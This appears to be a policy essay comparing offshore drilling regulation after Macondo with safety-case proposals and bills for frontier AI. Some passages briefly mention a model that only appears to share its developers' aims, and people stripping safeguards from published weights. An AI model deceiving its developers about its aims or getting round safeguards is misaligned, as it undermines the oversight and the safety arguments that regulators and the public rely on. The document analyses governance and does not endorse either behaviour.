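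BSEE reviews drilling applications against its technical rules, and an auditor later checks the operator's management system. SEMS does not require BSEE to accept a safety case for each facility. Deepwater projects, which include some of the country's most complex, are a partial exception, because BSEE must approve a Deepwater Operations Plan for them. The 2023 committee called this process "quite similar to the safety case" and judged it a notable success. The plans also introduced the ALARP principle to American deepwater operations.

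A more serious gap is that BSEE can require SEMS only of operators, although contractors do at least 80 per cent of the work offshore. Operators must ensure that their contractors' workers are competent. North Sea regulators can regulate contractors directly. At Macondo, BP, Transocean and the cementing company Halliburton all made mistakes and failed to give each other information they needed.

### Could BSEE have judged safety cases?

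The National Academies compared the three regulators in 2018, using figures mostly from 2015 and 2016.

| | Norway | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigs and platforms | About 140 | About 320 | About 2,160 |
| Regulator's offshore staff | 170 | 125 | 850 |
| Usual check | Regular meetings and announced visits | Planned visits of two or three days by specialists | Visits of a few hours with a checklist |

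BSEE and its British counterpart each had about one employee for every two and a half installations, but their staff did different jobs. American law requires an inspection of every platform at least once a year, so BSEE's inspectors flew from one to the next checking equipment against a list. In 2016 they issued nearly 2,400 notices of noncompliance, while the British regulator issued 35 enforcement notices in 2015 and settled most problems by discussion. Judging a safety case takes specialists who can challenge an operator's reasoning, and BSEE has struggled to hire engineers because the industry pays more.

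Most American platforms are small and stand in shallow water, and only about 50 deepwater installations produce most of the oil and gas. A safety case regime limited to the riskiest sites, as the Commission proposed, would have covered fewer platforms than Norway supervises, so the number of American platforms is a weaker objection to safety cases than it seems. BSEE would still have needed longer inspections and a much wider range of expertise, as the National Academies concluded in 2023.

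The American style of regulation was another obstacle. British and Norwegian regulators help operators improve their plans and rely on a good deal of trust. In the United States, relations between regulators and companies are more adversarial, and new rules must go through public comment and White House review. The 2018 committee thought it impractical for BSEE to collaborate with companies as closely as North Sea regulators do.

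### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of safety cases argue that each deepwater well has its own geology, pressures and mix of contractors, and that accidents can arise from combinations no rule-writer has foreseen. The operator knows most about these conditions, they say, so it should have to find the dangers and explain its controls. British and Norwegian officials add that companies become more careful when they cannot simply point to a rule they have followed. Much of this reasoning also supports SEMS, but a safety case has the extra benefit that the company must persuade an outsider before work starts.

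Rena Steinzor, a law professor, rejected the idea as soon as the Commission reported. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*, she called the British system essentially self-regulatory, because overworked officials read a long theoretical plan and then leave the company to carry it out. The American regulator had 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. She also objected that safety cases were secret and that British regulators valued a life too low. She wanted the government to require the best available fail-safe technology, train workers to use it and prosecute senior managers when things went wrong.

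Her best evidence came from Britain. In a review that began in 2005 and covered about 100 offshore installations, HSE found plant in poor condition on more than half. Ventilation systems meant to keep gas away from people failed 64 per cent of HSE's tests. Many operators had also used generic performance standards without adapting them to the installation. All these installations needed accepted safety cases, so acceptance does not guarantee maintenance. The findings do not show that prescriptive rules work better, though, because HSE had no comparable group of installations under such rules.

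Some of her other points are weaker. She wrote that a British operator does not have to spend more than £1 million per life saved, but the gross disproportion test can require more. In making the charge of self-regulation, she overlooks the Commission's demand for stricter prescriptive rules alongside safety cases. Her preferred remedy also has a poor precedent at Macondo, where the blowout preventer, a large valve assembly on the seabed, was supposed to be the fail-safe device. Industry and government both trusted it despite repeated warnings, and it failed to seal the well.

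Her objection to secrecy has held up better. British safety cases are not open to the public, so outsiders cannot check whether a regulator was right to accept one. The National Academies committee could not review a British case in 2018 and had to use one for a decommissioned rig from another North Sea country. SEMS has not solved this problem either, since BSEE does not release its safety profiles of individual operators and facilities.

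The shortage of capable officials counts against both approaches, because a weak regulator will accept bad safety cases and miss bad management systems. Fixed rules are easier for such a regulator to enforce. They are also easier for workers to understand, as a petrochemical union official told the 2018 committee. The official also doubted that workers had participated enough in SEMS for it to be effective.

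### What accident figures can show

Neither side can settle the argument with accident statistics, because disasters are too rare. Defenders of the British regime pointed out in 2011 that its part of the North Sea had seen no major catastrophe since Piper Alpha, 22 and a half years earlier. Suppose that such disasters strike at random, once every 20 years on average, and that the safety case changed nothing. The chance of a gap at least that long would be

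e^(−22.5/20) ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. The quiet years are therefore only slight evidence that the reform worked.

Smaller accidents are more frequent but hard to compare between countries. The National Academies reported that the United States averaged nearly 4 offshore deaths a year from 2009 to 2016, and the United Kingdom about 0.7 from 2007 to 2015. Only the American figure includes helicopter crashes, and about a third of the American deaths were from the *Deepwater Horizon* accident. Neither figure is adjusted for how many people worked offshore or for how long.

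Because disasters are rare, Norway's regulator tracks their warning signs. It combines gas leaks, well-control incidents, fires and other events into one weighted indicator, which suggested in 2018 that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade. The indicator is useful for spotting trends, but it doesn't show that functional regulation caused the fall. Norway had adopted functional regulation long before that decade began, and better technology or experience could have had the same effect.

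American expert committees have become more cautious about the evidence. In 2012 the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council reasoned from the causes of the blowout that the potential benefits of an effective regulatory system were "self-evident". By 2018 the National Academies accepted that any reduction in catastrophic risk from management-system rules "may not be provable empirically". They also found that claims that one type of regulation was better than another too often rested on anecdote.

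In 2023 the National Academies reviewed the American record since Macondo and found the trends in major-hazard incidents inconclusive. Losses of well control, for example, varied too much from year to year to show a direction. The committee believed the industry had become better at managing the risk of disaster, but this was expert judgement, and SEMS was only one of several changes. BSEE had also issued new well-control rules, and companies had plugged more than 1,800 old wells in shallow water.

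Better data may come from SafeOCS, a confidential programme for reporting near misses and other incidents. Companies responsible for 92 per cent of American offshore production now contribute voluntarily, but reaching that level took more than a decade because many feared that lawyers would use the reports against them. To reassure them, the programme hides each company's identity even from BSEE, so BSEE cannot follow up a worrying report with the operator.

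## Which features do proposals for frontier AI borrow, and which do they leave out?

Developers have only a few years of experience with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and researchers have looked to older industries for ways to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case before each major decision, such as a release. An independent reviewer would examine it, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. The model would be presumed unsafe until the developer showed otherwise. The paper takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence and cites nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as precedents. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

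Legislation on frontier AI has developed separately from the safety case proposals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Union has a code of practice that developers may sign as one way of complying with its AI Act. In the US Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act would go further than California's law, though the last is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Six companies have joined a nonbinding accord with the White House.

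| Feature | Where it comes from | Closest AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the developer | UK nuclear, UK and Australian offshore | Approval before release under the MONITOR Act | Bill |
| Structured argument | UK nuclear and defence | Safety cases in company frameworks; risk justifications under the EU code | Voluntary |
| Numerical risk limits | UK nuclear | An illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues | Proposal only |
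| Acceptance before operation | UK nuclear, UK and Australian offshore | MONITOR Act approval; power to block a release under the SAFE AI Act | Bills |
| Whole life cycle | UK nuclear | SB 53's provisions on internal use; tests before internal use under the SAFE AI Act | Law; draft bill |
| Revision triggers | Australian offshore | SB 53's yearly framework review and new report for a substantially changed model | Law |
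| Independent review | Defence and rail | Auditors under the White House accord; verification organisations under FRONTIER and MONITOR | Voluntary; bills |
| Audited management system | US offshore | The framework SB 53 requires, with no compulsory audit | Law |

### What the companies borrowed

AI developers have adopted the structured argument of a safety case more readily than external review. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies by which a company tests its models and decides what protection they need. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can be generally released only after an internal governance body has judged its safety case adequate. Anthropic's 2024 policy borrowed more loosely, using internal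 reports on capabilities and safeguards that the company described as inspired by safety case methods. In both companies, the people who accept the argument work for the company that wrote it, whereas Britain's train operators had to persuade Railtrack, a separate company.

A framework also differs from a safety case because it covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one model in one setting. A developer could show that it had fully followed its framework and still have no safety case. Buhl and colleagues argue that the case must also justify the framework. For example, if the company treats models below some capability threshold as safe, it has to explain why the threshold is in the right place.

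Their sketch of a safety case concerns an imagined model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million. To do this, it makes an "inability argument", which is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts identify the capabilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and the developer tests whether the model has them. Outside testers try to prove the developer wrong, and a forecast covers improvements after release. The developer must write a new case if better prompts and supporting software improve the model by more than the amount expected in a year, or if further training uses over a tenth of the original computing power.

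The sketch contains several features that are rare elsewhere in AI policy, including a numerical limit and a trigger for revision. The limit is demanding, since it equals the frequency at which ONR's inspectors stop seeking improvements for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more. But the sketch's creators offered it only as an illustration, and an inability argument stops working once tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use those capabilities. Buhl and her co-authors acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance of that kind.

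### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Safety engineers begin identifying hazards while a system is still being designed. They eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, record what remains and continue this work until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly start when the model is finished, and the developer argues that it is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds at the engines are only one part of the safety argument. They argue that if AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries, they need to adopt those industries' methods too.

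For AI, starting earlier might mean removing material about weapons from the training data. It might also mean asking whether a new architecture will make a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, before building the model. Feakins and colleagues' own example covers two dangers: a model that helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, they divide the argument into controls during development, at release and afterwards.

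The criticism is fair to much of the early work but fits some of it less well. Buhl and her co-authors used release as their main example but also said that a safety case could inform the decision to begin training. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have since discussed development too. Feakins and colleagues find that discussion thin and object to its idea of a separate "pretraining safety case" because they think it would break up a process that needs judging as a whole. British nuclear licensees, however, write separate cases for design, construction and operation. Dividing the work by stage is established practice, provided each case takes up the assumptions of the one before.

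*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, a later paper from January 2026, also fills some of the gap. It offers reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence, including patterns for models that change after release, which addresses the complaint about treating a safety case as a single event. The more important part of the criticism remains unaddressed, because a template cannot make a developer look for hazards before training.

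It is less clear what evidence an earlier start would produce. An engineer can calculate from a blade's shape and material how much force it will withstand, but no one can make a comparable calculation for a large model, whose abilities emerge from training in ways its developers do not fully predict. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers cannot completely remove weapons-related knowledge from such large training datasets. In their example, the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, finds this imperfect and adds another training method to reduce the remaining risk. The developer has to test the model to learn whether either method worked. An AI safety case will therefore rely more on tests than an engine's does, however early the developer begins.

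Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" on developers, harming their own reasoning. A team that has to argue that its system is safe may stop looking for ways it could be dangerous. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that he has described "paper safety", a failure safety engineers have long recognised, and that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development.

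This answers only part of the objection. The Nimrod safety case team had a hazard log and an established method but still assumed that the aircraft was safe. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it has at least as strong a reason to conclude that the model is safe. The better protection is to make somebody responsible for finding evidence against the case, as Defence Standard 00-56 now does by requiring counter-evidence.

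An earlier AI proposal, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in 2024, went further by suggesting that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues dismiss the idea because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But the rejection of risk cases as a replacement does not show that they would fail alongside safety cases. Pairing the two would require someone to make the opposing argument, which nobody did for Nimrod.

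### Acceptance, or another SEMS?

SB 53 most resembles SEMS, the American offshore rule. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models that it runs only internally. It must report serious incidents to the state, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Like SEMS, the law does not set a required level of safety. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, but sets no limit on the probability of one. The law does not require an official to accept the framework or the model. A developer that follows a weak framework is therefore in a better legal position than one that breaks a demanding framework.

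Unlike SEMS, California does not require outside audits, but it goes further than SEMS in making developers publish their frameworks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer comes closer to writing a safety case under the EU code. It reports to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and in what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, but it does not have to wait for the office to agree.

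The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would add the missing decision by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does in effect. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that the President had signed an order setting up voluntary evaluation and early access to models, which is the public basis for the current practice. A statute would make a refusal of approval enforceable. Even so, approving a model differs from accepting a safety case. Under MONITOR, independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations, and a model might be approved on its test results without the developer having to argue that those were the right tests.

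FRONTIER, Representative Lori Trahan's bill, also relies on verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it looks like SEMS with a power to stop a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act borrows more from prescriptive regulation. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public use, and the models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. This is close to the hybrid that the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council suggested after Macondo. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

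These proposals differ from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in who carries the burden of proof. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A British offshore operator carries the burden of proof itself, whereas Anthropic's draft would have placed it on the regulator, which knows less about the model than the company does.

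The most immediate change in the United States is a form of audit. On 3 December the government and the companies set deadlines for four goals of their accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports that control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. A draft bill from June would have made third-party audits compulsory, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. SEMS audits revealed large differences between operators, so audits under the accord may be informative too, but because the companies hire the auditors, this will only work if auditors can report problems without losing the contract.

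Britain has exported the safety case to several industries but has no law of its own on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". It also finds no definition of acceptable risks, no legal access to models, no independent verification and no power to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm.

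Together these would supply most of what ONR already has: a general duty on the operator, risk levels, access, and the power to refuse permission. Evidence before release is the part closest to a safety case, but it becomes one only if the developer must argue from the evidence to a conclusion about safety. It brings acceptance only if release must wait for the regulator's decision. Ministers have not gone that far. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles, including human control and independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the companies. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange, in which Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. British offshore safety cases are also confidential, but a public regulator has read them in full.

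### Where the analogy strains

AI has no long record of failures from which to estimate risk. Suppose a developer wanted to prove from experience alone that it met the limit of 1 in 10 million a year. To be 95 per cent confident, it would need about

3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million

years of operation without a catastrophe. Nuclear licensees cannot wait that long either. They estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures, using decades of data on pumps, valves and pipes. AI developers have no comparable figures for a model's safeguards, and someone who finds a way round one safeguard may get past the others by the same route.

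There is no agreement on tolerable risk either. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity appears infinite and an ordinary risk calculation breaks down. ALARP, which they suggest as a way out, doesn't solve the problem because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

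When the harm is finite, a safeguard's value depends almost entirely on which harm is chosen. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per life, a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million is worth about £226 a year if the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, and about £1.8 billion a year if it would kill all eight billion. ALARP can guide spending only after someone has decided which catastrophe to plan for, and the Commons committee is right that this decision belongs to a government answerable to Parliament.

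A general-purpose model also lacks the "given application" in the defence definition. Buhl and her co-authors allow the setting to be as broad as release to the public, with conditions on who has access and which safeguards are running. The developer can enforce these conditions while the model stays on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A regulator could then withdraw its acceptance, as NOPSEMA can, but could not make anyone stop using the model. The safety case for such a release would have to hold for every later modification.

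Models that run on the developer's own computers change often. A developer might alter a model several times in the 30 days that NOPSEMA has to assess a revised safety case. Australia's exemption for small changes is a partial answer, but it is harder to tell which changes to an AI model are small. A little extra training or new supporting software can alter what a model can do, so the trigger for revising a safety case would have to depend on measured capabilities as well as the size of the change.

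One of the main arguments Buhl and her co-authors make for safety cases is that goal-based regulation suits unfamiliar systems because it leaves the method open. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules for models that may be obsolete within a year. But even a new reactor obeys familiar physics, and an inspector can check the calculations. Goal-based regulation lets developers choose the method, but if no method yet gives good evidence, a regulator applying the same burden of proof would have to refuse the most dangerous models until one does.
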